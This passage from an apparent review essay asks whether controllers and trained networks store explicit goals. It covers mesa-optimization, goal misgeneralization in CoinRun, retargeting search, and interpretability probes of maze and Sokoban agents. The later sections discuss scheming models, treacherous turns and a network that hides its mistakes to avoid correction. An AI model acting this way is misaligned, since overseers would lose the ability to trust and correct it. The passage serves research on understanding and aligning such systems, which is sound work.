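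So the principle establishes that some controllers must contain a model that an engineer can identify. But it applies only to controllers that remove error completely and keep doing so when conditions change. A thermostat doesn't need an integrator if its owner is content with 19.85 degrees, and neither does a body whose temperature settles wherever its separate loops balance.

The principle also doesn't require a stored target. The integrator's rule is equivalent to z' = 10 − 0.5x, and a device built in that form stores 10 and 0.5 but not 20. Doubling the 0.5 would make the room settle at 10 degrees, as with Controller B. The device needs the integrator to hold the room at exactly 20 in any weather, but its target can be as implicit as B's.

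The more abstract versions of the theorem place the goal outside the controller by definition. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, define a regulation problem as an environment, a plant and a set of target states, and the controller as whatever solves that problem. They note that the theorem also assumes the whole system must reach the target states from any starting point and stay there. Another of its assumptions seems to them "rather difficult to motivate".

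### The doorstop's beliefs

Some of the same researchers have proved a theorem that covers every regulator, but in it both the model and the goal depend on an observer. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider an agent and an environment that affect each other deterministically in discrete steps. The agent doesn't need to see the whole environment or to be optimal. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined agent-environment states. The agent counts as a good regulator if the good set contains a group of states that the pair never leaves once it has entered.

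Take a thermostat whose only internal state is "on" or "off". While it is on, the room warms by one degree a minute, and while it is off, the room cools by one. It switches off when it reads 21 and on when it reads 19. If it is on and the room is at 19, the pair will go through the following states and then repeat them:

| Thermostat | Room |
|---|---|
| On | 19 |
| On | 20 |
| Off | 21 |
| Off | 20 |

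When the thermostat is on, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, so an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20. Similarly, the observer can interpret "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20 and heated it for a minute would expect it to be at 20 or 21. If they then got a reading of 21, they would conclude that it was at 21. At the same reading, the thermostat switches to "off", the belief that includes 21.

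Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator can be interpreted as having beliefs about its environment, updating them consistently, and acting so that, according to those beliefs, its goal stays satisfied. This includes systems that regulate themselves, so an animal that keeps its temperature steady has a model of its surroundings in this sense.

The theorem also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so under the theorem it has one unchanging belief, which is that the door is somewhere in the range where it should be. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. At the other extreme, they describe a detective who questions witnesses and eliminates suspects, and whose beliefs depend on what the detective finds. They don't yet have a measure for the cases in between.

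The goal in this theorem is the good set, which the observer chooses. For the thermostat, an observer could choose "between 19 and 21 degrees" or "between 10 and 30", and the proof would work for either. Virgo and colleagues accept this, saying that the goals and beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent. Their result is a precise form of Dennett's idea that we can treat a system as an agent if doing so fits its behaviour, so it can't show that the system stores a goal.

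### Extracting a world model from an agent

Richens and colleagues require much more of their agent. It receives a goal as an instruction and has to do well at a family of goals, some with many steps. They prove that someone can work out the transition probabilities of the agent's environment by giving it instructions and watching what it does, without looking inside the agent.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70 percent of pushes. The experimenter instructs the agent either to press a red button and then have the door open on at most 6 of the next 10 pushes, or to press a blue button and then have it open on more than 6. The blue outcome has a probability of 65 percent, so a competent agent will press blue. If the experimenter replaces 6 with 7 in both bets, the red outcome has a probability of 62 percent, and the agent will press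 red. The switch between 6 and 7 shows that the door opens on roughly 70 percent of pushes.

More pushes give a sharper estimate. Let P be the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate. Let n be the depth of the goals, meaning the number of steps that the agent has to achieve in order. The agent may fall short of the best possible chance of success by a fraction of up to δ. The error is then at most

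|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the door, a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.065 of the truth. An agent that achieves only half the best possible chance of success gives an estimate within 0.092. Rare events are harder to estimate, because the error can be large compared with a small P, and the agent may not need to know about them.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which the agent can see everything and get from any state to any other. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that violated the theorem's competence assumption by failing completely at some goals. The researchers could still recover a good model on average from these agents, and its error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

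However, Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal behaviour need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities if the agent's goals are all about what happens immediately after its first action.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. For the theorem to apply, an agent that acts partly at random must achieve more than half of the best possible chance of success. The experimenter gets a less accurate model from such an agent, but acting at random doesn't let it avoid learning about its environment. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds with a narrower range of goals.

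These proofs treat the agent as a function from instructions to behaviour, and a giant table could compute the same function. Someone could calculate the probability of the door opening from the table, so the table would contain it in roughly the sense that Controller B contains 20. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) examines the agent's internal state instead. Its agent is not told which task or environment it is in and has only its own experience to go on, so whatever it knows about its situation has to be in its memory.

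Richens and colleagues infer a world model from an agent's behaviour and a given goal. Planning instead derives behaviour from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour and a world model. Because the experimenter supplies the goal, Richens and colleagues' theorem can't show whether the agent has one of its own. It also doesn't show that the agent searches, since the lookup table never compares alternatives.

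### Does agent-like behaviour need an agent-like structure?

A theorem that provided all three would answer a question from the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant, which *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* quotes: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture? The obvious counterexample is a lookup table that lists a good action for every situation. But such a table would be very hard to obtain, and perhaps only an agent could have filled it in. A longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the system's history instead of in the system itself.

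Q-learning tests this longer form. It is a model-free training method that produces a large table of estimated rewards, which the system uses to pick the best action. The system's behaviour may look purposeful although it contains no world model and no separate goal. Defenders of the conjecture can answer that the agent was the training process, much as Kenton and colleagues counted a thermostat together with its designers.

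An ant colony is harder to explain in this way. It finds food, defends itself and repairs its nest, but no ant has a plan of the colony, and evolution produced it. One could call evolution an agent, with the world as its model and the deaths of unsuccessful insects as its search. The conjecture might then be true, but only because "model" and "search" would cover almost anything that produces a well-adapted result, so it would no longer help predict what is inside an ant.

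In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asks whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states is very likely to contain a world model and a search process. Alex Flint replied with possible counterexamples. A virus can make most of a population cough, and a computer running a program that exploits an unknown flaw in other computers can take over thousands of them without any plan of its own.

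Other commenters answered that neither does this robustly, because people develop immunity or invent vaccines, and somebody repairs the flaw. A planner whose first method failed would look for another. Wentworth agreed that robustness should be part of the problem. One commenter imagined a thermostat that could keep a room warm even if a hostile civilisation tried to cool it. Such a thermostat would be much more likely than Controller A to contain a world model.

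Flint also described a program that plans without ever storing an overall picture of the world. It starts with a rough plan and samples several possible worlds, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence. It improves the plan slightly for each world in proportion to its weight, then samples again. It ends up with the same plan it would have reached by working out the probabilities first, though usually after more computation. The goal seems harder to remove than the picture of the world, because the program needs some standard for what counts as improving the plan.

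In 2024, a team led by Alex Altair tried to formulate the question mathematically. Their working definition of an agent is a system with a world model, a planning module, and a representation of values that it uses to choose between predicted outcomes. The representation of values is a goal representation, so a theorem about such agents would cover goals as well as models.

They propose to run every possible policy in every environment of some large class and keep the policies that perform well. The class has to be varied, because simple rules can solve simple problems. In a maze without loops, for example, always following the left wall leads to the exit. They would also limit each policy's description length, roughly the size of the shortest program for it, to exclude lookup tables, which soon grow enormous. But too tight a limit would exclude real agents too. They hope that as the policies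 run longer, perform better and get shorter, the survivors must come closer to having the three parts.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* contains no theorem, and its author does not yet call the idea a conjecture, because nobody has defined the "degree of agent structure" that the remaining programs are supposed to have. Excluding tables is also only a first step. Harwood's example is a program that must find the square of a number's last digit. A table of every possible number would be infinitely long, but a program that first isolates the last digit needs a table with only ten rows. That program captures something real about the problem but is still not an agent.

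### When a controller has to remember its goal

If we reverse the order of Wentworth's two rounds of information, so that the instruction comes before the readings, a controller has to carry its goal. Suppose a thermostat receives its target once, in the morning, and then has only temperature readings for the rest of the day. Targets of 20 and 22 call for different amounts of heat in the same room, so the thermostat must keep something that differs between them. If it has to minimise storage, it will keep only what distinguishes instructions that call for different behaviour.

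This argument shows that the controller must contain the information, but not in what form. The thermostat could store 20 and 2, as Controller A does, or 40 and 2, as Controller B does, and either pair determines the other. Proofs about the amount of information in a controller therefore can't distinguish A from B. If the target is 20 every day, the controller has no instruction to remember, so a compiled policy is enough.

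## Why does the difference matter for trained AI systems?

A network that scores well in training could store a target, as Controller A does, or have one built into its weights, as Controller B does. AI safety researchers want to know which, because a network with a stored goal might act differently in situations that never came up in training, and because someone might be able to find a stored goal and replace it.

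### What counts as an optimizer

Most of this debate starts from a definition proposed in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A training procedure is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that improve a score. If the procedure produces a network that also searches, using its own objective, the network is a mesa-optimizer and its objective is the mesa-objective.

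A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the designer, not the cap, compared possible ways of holding the water in. Similarly, an image-recognition network can make very few errors without searching for ways to avoid them.

Hubinger and colleagues based their definition on structure because almost anything has an objective if only behaviour counts. A bottle cap perfectly achieves the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but that objective is as trivial as the cost function that rewarded a controller for following its own rule. The mesa-objective should be a better guide to behaviour in new situations than the training score, because the network uses the mesa-objective to work out each action, while the score has no further effect once training ends. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. If it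 searches for routes to red things, it should competently find its way to the furniture in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

This argument assumes that a system that searches will pursue something coherent. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence.

They also give a toy model of when training would produce search. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. Suppose training supplies P bits in total, there are N kinds of problem that need completely different solutions, and it costs f(x) bits of training to build a network that can do x bits of search for itself. Training has to spread its remaining bits over all N kinds, but the network can apply its whole search to the problem in front of it. Each problem therefore gets

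(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. If P is 100 and f(x) is x², then with 2 kinds of problem the best x is 1, and each problem gets 50.5 bits instead of the 50 it would get without search. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10, and each problem gets 10 bits instead of 5.

Varied tasks should therefore favour search, and a network that searches needs some standard for ranking its options. A preference for short programs may also favour search, since a list of every turn through one long maze can be longer than a program that solves any maze. Pressure to answer quickly works against search, because it favours answers already worked out during training.

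### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in reply to the 2019 paper, arguing that the paper's definition of optimization leaves out much of what people mean by the word. Selection means trying options, evaluating each one, and keeping the best. Someone who trains a network can try a million settings of its weights, and only the final one matters. Control means steering through a single course of events. A missile flies once, and each turn it makes affects which turns are still possible. Demski also counts a gambler at a row of slot machines as an example of control, even though the options are the same every time, because every pull costs money.

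Demski's examples run from a bottle cap, which has no real sensors or moving parts, to a chess program:

| System | Stored goal | World model | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Not in the ordinary sense | No |
| Plant | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Guided missile | Yes | A simple one | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |

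Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition. It is a controller, since it plays each game once and every move counts, but it chooses its moves by selection. Demski thinks systems become agent-like at some point before they use selection this way. An ordinary thermostat meets half of the definition because it stores a target, but it does not search. A guided missile that steers by fixed formulas does not search either, so it has no "goal" in the mesa-optimizer sense.

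One co-author of the 2019 paper accepted the distinction and explained why the paper had concentrated on selection. Given a very unusual input, a system that selects will still choose whatever scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and thought a definition based purely on behaviour would be better, since a system does damage through its behaviour. The team had not been able to find such a definition.

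The low confidence seems justified. Controller A doesn't search, but its formula gives a sensible answer at −30 degrees as well as at 18. A chess program with the wrong rules for moving a knight would search just as much as one with the right rules, but play badly. How well a system handles unusual inputs depends on its world model and on how its formulas extend to new cases, and search doesn't guarantee that either is good.

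Another complaint is that the definition fits very few systems, perhaps not even people. Hubinger and colleagues use human brains as an example of mesa-optimizers. Evolution produced brains by selecting for reproduction, but people often pursue other things. They refer to an objective function stored in the brain, but nobody has found one. The experiments with spoiled food suggest that a rat stores how much it wants a particular food, which is much less than a single function that scores whole plans. If people have no such function, the definition excludes the most capable planners we know of.

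### Answers worked out in advance, and goals that don't come apart

Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, distinguishes two kinds of system by when they optimize. A direct optimizer computes a new answer for each situation, usually by planning. An amortised optimizer learns a mapping from situations to good answers during training, which takes a lot of computation but lets it make many later decisions with little. It is a compiled policy that can also estimate good answers for situations it was not trained on.

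Millidge expects systems that search and amortised systems to behave differently outside their training. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough computing time, and with more time it may play moves unlike any it has played before. An amortised player has to learn from millions of games, and how it plays in an unfamiliar position depends on how well its learned mapping extends there. Millidge thinks amortised systems are probably much safer, since they should mostly stay close to what they have already done.

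Many real systems combine the two. AlphaGo used learned networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a search to improve on the suggestions. People seem to combine habit and planning too. Millidge also thought that a network's fixed number of steps would make it hard to search a large tree of options while producing a single output, but that a search could extend over many outputs if the network could write notes to itself. Language models that write out their reasoning before answering now work roughly this way.

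Whether a system searches for answers or relies on amortised ones, worked out in advance, doesn't settle whether it represents a goal. A driver who looks up routes in a printed book of directions relies on amortised answers but still has an explicit destination.

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness by how neatly a system's goal separates from the rest of the system. A clean system has a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever the slot contains, so changing the contents redirects the engine. In a messy system, the apparent goal comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are skills. Controller B is a very small example of a messy system because its 2 serves two functions at once.

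Carlsmith puts people somewhere in the middle. They can work out how to do almost any task described to them, but they also take a cookie because they happen to walk past the jar. Rules of thumb often work better than explicit reasoning. A bond trader with well-trained instincts may beat one who reasons through each trade, although the same instincts could fail badly in another market.

If goals and skills are mixed, a new goal can also make a system worse at its job. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people who apply to work on a factory farm. One loves animals and wants to donate the wages to animal charities, while the other enjoys the work. The animal lover will probably do the job less well, however hard they try, because their horror at the work keeps interfering.

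Richard Ngo, in *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), questions another part of the 2019 definition, the idea that a goal is a function that scores outcomes. Ngo suggests that a goal may be more like a world model that describes how the world should be instead of how it is. An architect may have a detailed idea of a great cathedral and be able to keep moving a design closer to it, but be unable to say how many points a different cathedral deserves. Ngo links this to control, which works best near the goal, and says that someone far from a goal first has to select a plan. For example, a schoolchild who hopes to run a large company can't get there by small corrections alone.

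Controllers can store a goal as a description of the desired state or as a formula for scoring outcomes. Controller A encodes its target of 20 the same way as its temperature reading, so the target is a one-number description of the desired room. The tank's planning controller stored a formula that could score any error and any amount of effort. An engineer who searched only for a scoring formula would find the goal in the tank's controller and miss the one in Controller A. The same search could miss a goal that a trained network stores as a description.

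Ngo calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and admits to not knowing exactly what a world model is. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* offers a more concrete case, the decision transformer, which is a network that learns to predict recorded games. Given a win as the result, it predicts the player's next move, and the system makes that move. The system has an explicit goal, which anyone can change by entering a different result, but it has no scoring function and does no search. It also makes odd mistakes, because the move that winners usually make is not always the one most likely to win.

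### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real failure of the same kind as the one in the imaginary maze with red doors. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. A program generated the levels, so the network could not succeed by memorising a few of them. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still dodging obstacles competently.

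They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. More varied training greatly reduced this. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that generalized correctly after continuing to learn on the changed levels without reward information. The original training evidently did not settle whether to go for the coin or the end of the level.

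It is less clear that the agent had a goal of reaching the end. The rule "move right, and jump over anything in the way" would produce much the same behaviour without representing any outcome. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and kept going every time, so it did not treat the wall as a destination. That fits a rule for moving right, but also a stored goal of being as far right as possible.

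The training method also used a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. The researchers showed it 950 images from different stages of levels. Its estimates were much higher near the end wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. When the wall was passable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it, but the agent ran straight past that point. The critic's estimates help train the part that chooses actions, but that part doesn't have to use them when it acts. Someone who concluded from the critic's high estimates near the wall that the wall was the agent's goal would have predicted the wrong behaviour. A similar problem arises with the rats that disliked spoiled pellets but kept pressing the lever.

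In another of the experiments, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. This looks more like a learned attraction to the sight of keys than a plan to own them, but an agent with a stored goal of getting keys could also mistake a picture for a key, so the error doesn't show whether the agent had such a goal.

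The formal definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't settle whether a system represents its goal either, because it uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices, which is based only on behaviour. In a small grid, that method assigned a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old position, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point changed. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

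CoinRun is therefore good evidence that a system trained with the right reward can still learn to do the wrong thing competently. It provides very little evidence about whether explicit goals generalise better than learned responses. An agent that stored "reach the right-hand end" and planned its route would have missed the coin just as often as one with a habit of running right. An agent that stored "get the coin" would have done better because it had the right goal, not because the goal was explicit.

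Whether an agent stores a goal or only acts as if it had one should matter more when its usual behavior stops working. If the only way to the right-hand end began with a long detour to the left, an agent with a stored goal and a good enough world model could take the detour, while an agent that only had a habit of running right would get stuck against the first wall. But an agent could also succeed by following a rule it had learned on similar detours. Looking inside the network would be a more direct test, and researchers have since done this with networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

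### Replacing the goal

If a network stores its goal, developers might not need training to produce the right one. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes to "just retarget the search". Researchers would first find the network's internal concept of something they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They would then find its general-purpose search process and connect the two, so that the search looked for ways to bring about what the user intends. The technician did the same to Controller A, on a far smaller scale, by replacing 20 with 22.

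Wentworth's proposal assumes that the network has learned a usable concept of the desired goal and contains a search process that can work towards many different goals. If both assumptions hold, the proposal would eliminate what Hubinger and colleagues call the inner alignment problem, the possible mismatch between the mesa-objective and the training objective. Wentworth concedes that someone would still have to pick the right goal, that researchers would probably have to repeat the edit throughout training, and that the method does not seem robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

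In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the systems people care about would contain such a search. A network that can do 10¹⁵ calculations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the work would be coming up with those plans, and editing the goal would not change how the network does that.

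How well an edit to a system's goal works depends heavily on how many plans the system compares. Suppose one plan in a thousand suits the new goal, and the part that suggests plans is no better than chance at finding one because it learned to serve the old goal. If the system compares ten plans, there is about a 1 percent chance that any will suit the new goal. If it compares 10,000, it will almost certainly find one that does. The same edit could therefore work well on a system that compares many plans and do almost nothing to one that compares only a few, even though both store their goal in one place.

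Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Its search could in principle be used for any goal, but it is fast because of shortcuts its makers developed for winning. If the goal were changed to ending up with as many pawns as possible, its methods for judging positions would give misleading results, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The program has an explicit goal and a search, but much of its skill is a compiled policy for winning.

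Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the destination is a useful guide whatever the destination is. A general search process could also work out new shortcuts for a new goal, as Wentworth said people do all the time. Wentworth gave the example of a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice.

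Shah then asked which goal the researchers would edit. A system that solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones keeps setting itself new targets, so some other part must be choosing them. Wentworth replied that they should edit only the outermost search, the one that starts all the others. Shah found this design plausible but expected real systems to depend more on training for particular tasks and less on search. They also disagreed about whether someone with full access to a human brain could easily retarget it. Wentworth expected that this would work but that the result would be quite unlike a normal person.

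Carlsmith's messy systems may not even have an outermost goal to edit. Changing what such a system pursues could require changing its tastes, its habits and what it pays attention to, much as the technician would have had to rewrite all 201 rows of the reactor's table.

Retargeting was still part of Wentworth's programme in *The Plan* (2025), which describes the main obstacle as understanding how minds form the concepts they do. A commenter objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human mind. If so, even an AI system with a perfectly clean goal slot might have no simple concept of human values for its search to aim at.

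### Harm without a stored goal

A system does not need a stored goal to be dangerous. If Controller B's designer had wired in 120 instead of 40, it would heat the room toward 60 degrees, as Controller A would with 60 in its memory cell. Langosco and colleagues argue that a system that competently pursues the wrong thing may do more harm than one that fails, because it can use its abilities to reach very bad outcomes. They note that this can happen without mesa-optimization.

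Demski makes the same point about systems that resemble very complex thermostats or plants. They might steer powerfully towards something harmful without searching through options, so measures aimed at search could miss them. However, they would not carry out what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it concludes from its planning that it can safely stop. In the discussion of the 2019 paper, Demski observed that limiting a network's computation might prevent an internal search but would not rule out a missile-like system, which stores a goal and pursues it with formulas that need little computation.

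Treacherous turns seem to need something closer to an explicit goal. Carlsmith calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Such a model has to behave well because it calculates that doing so is useful, and be ready to stop if the calculation changes. A model whose helpfulness is only a set of habits can't do this. Carlsmith concludes that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than many training tasks do, but adds that messy goals are compatible with seeking power, as they are in people.

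A stored goal also makes some harms harder to foresee. If a planning system stores the goal of keeping a room at 60 degrees and someone opens a window to cool the room, the system might lock the window, even if nothing like that happened in training. Controller B could not do this, and a network with only learned responses would probably do it only if training had favoured something similar. But large models are trained on a huge range of situations, and training may favour some harmful responses. A network that scored better whenever it hid its mistakes might keep hiding them without having a goal of avoiding correction, so researchers who looked inside it for that goal would not find one to edit.

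## What has been found inside networks trained to play games?

Games are useful for looking for goals inside networks because their rules define success exactly and researchers can set up the same position as often as they like. Researchers have most closely examined networks that play a maze game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, or chess.

### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers usually read a quantity from a network by training a probe. They freeze the network, run it on thousands of examples, label each example with the quantity, and train the probe to predict the label from the network's activations. A linear probe only multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so it can't do much calculation of its own.

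A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose an engineer adds a circuit to Controller B that divides its 40 by its 2 and stores the result in a cell that nothing else reads. A probe would find 20 in that cell, but writing 22 there would not warm the room. A probe that could divide would find 20 even in the original Controller B, because the probe would do the division itself.

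To check that a probe is reading information from the network rather than computing it itself, researchers train the same kind of probe on the network's raw input, or on a network with random weights. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes this check on a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from the trained network but not from one with random weights. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on it. The network therefore uses an internal record of the board, which is part of a world model. It only predicts legal moves, which doesn't require a goal of winning.

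That edit was an activation intervention. Researchers can also set activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a run on another example, or add a fixed list of numbers to them (a steering vector). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the effects of steering depend heavily on the layer and the strength of the edit, and that steering may suppress a symptom without changing the underlying computation. Any large enough edit can disrupt a network, so a good experiment compares the edit with a random one of similar size.

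### A mouse, some cheese and one edited number

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the CoinRun agent, also trained networks to guide a mouse to cheese through a maze. One of these networks was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

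In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71 percent of them. Three distances predicted its choice 82 percent of the time. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which seemed to affect the choice even when the number of steps to the cheese was the same. A shortest-route planner would ignore straight-line distance, since the mouse can't walk through walls.

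The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers looked at pictures of these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 percent when the cheese was in the same place.

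The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, to a high value. The mouse often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, chose a square, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct steps on the direct route there. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse makes every step correctly only 1.3 percent of the time, and 0.695 means 2.6 percent.

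The edits were least effective for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the mouse more strongly than any edit did, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. The 11 channels also seem to encode more than the cheese's position. Replacing their activations with those from a maze with cheese in the same place changed the mouse's move probabilities by 0.88 percentage points on average, compared with 1.26 when the cheese was elsewhere. If the channels encoded only the cheese's position, the change with cheese in the same place should have been close to zero. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by only about 0.6 points.

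Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations that are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The channels clearly help to select actions, but they might represent where the cheese is rather than where the mouse should go. If so, editing them changes the network's information about the cheese but not its goal, just as holding a candle under a thermostat changes the temperature reading but not the target. In another experiment, the researchers subtracted the difference that the cheese made to the network's activations. This often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the subtraction removed information about the cheese rather than a goal.

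But the same internal state can both describe the world and set a target. A thermostat could use a camera to read a number from a card on the wall, then heat the room to that temperature. The stored number would both describe the card and set the target. Editing it would change the room's temperature, but the rule "match the card" would still be in the wiring. The maze network may work similarly, with the cheese's position in its activations and the tendency to approach cheese in its weights. Editing the activations changed where the mouse went, but didn't make it seek something other than cheese.

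The researchers did not find a comparable set of channels for the mouse's other apparent goal, the top-right corner. They made a steering vector by comparing two versions of a maze, one with its extreme top-right corner open and one with it closed. Adding the vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. If the vector simply measured how much the corner attracts the mouse, subtracting it should have had the opposite effect to adding it.

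### Plans on a Sokoban board

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled area. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level impossible to solve. Planning ahead is therefore useful.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) that plays Sokoban very well. Its memory has three layers of 32 channels, each with the same layout as the board. It updates this memory three times before every move, and each update is called a tick. The training is model-free, so it is given neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure. But it solves more levels if researchers make it stand still for a few steps before its first move, as though it were using the time to plan.

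Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these networks. For each square of the board, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right or never. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

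The probes worked well. For box pushes, a probe of the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions, on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. A probe given only the same square of the actual board scored 0.31 for one direction and zero for the others. That comparison is a little unfair because a single square contains no information about its neighbours, but even a probe given a three-by-three patch scored only about 0.4.

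When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network does not seem to store its plan as a list of moves, such as left, left, up, since probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only somewhat better than probes of the raw board.

The routes also improved with each tick. In one set of levels, the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time steps when the corridor was two squares long and three when it was 14 squares long. The decoded plans showed a route growing back from the far end of the corridor, and the agent's first move changed once the route reached the entrance.

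To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They took the weights that a probe used to detect "never" and added them to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size from probes with random weights. The table gives the percentage of successes.

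| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| Second | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| Third | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for the agent's route are strong in every layer. The results for the box's route are weaker, especially in the first layer, where random edits were more than half as effective as the real ones. Random edits may sometimes have worked just by disrupting the short route. The results of random edits also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for the agent's route in the third layer.

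The researchers also improved the agent's play by editing its plan. Without extra time to compute, the agent failed all 200 levels in a set with blockable corridors. With the right edit, it could solve levels in this set, much as if it had been given that extra time.

These experiments are good evidence that the Sokoban network searches, and that it has enough of a world model to predict where pushes lead. Researchers can read and change the arrows inside this network, whereas they could not tell from choices alone whether the recurrent network that Wang and colleagues trained on the two-step task was planning.

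*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied the probes for the agent's moves to four larger recurrent networks. A network with four layers had a more complete plan at first than one with two, but the two-layer network seemed to catch up over the next few moves, and both solved nearly the same share of levels. The study read the plans without editing them, so it does not show whether the networks depend on those plans.

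### How the plans grow

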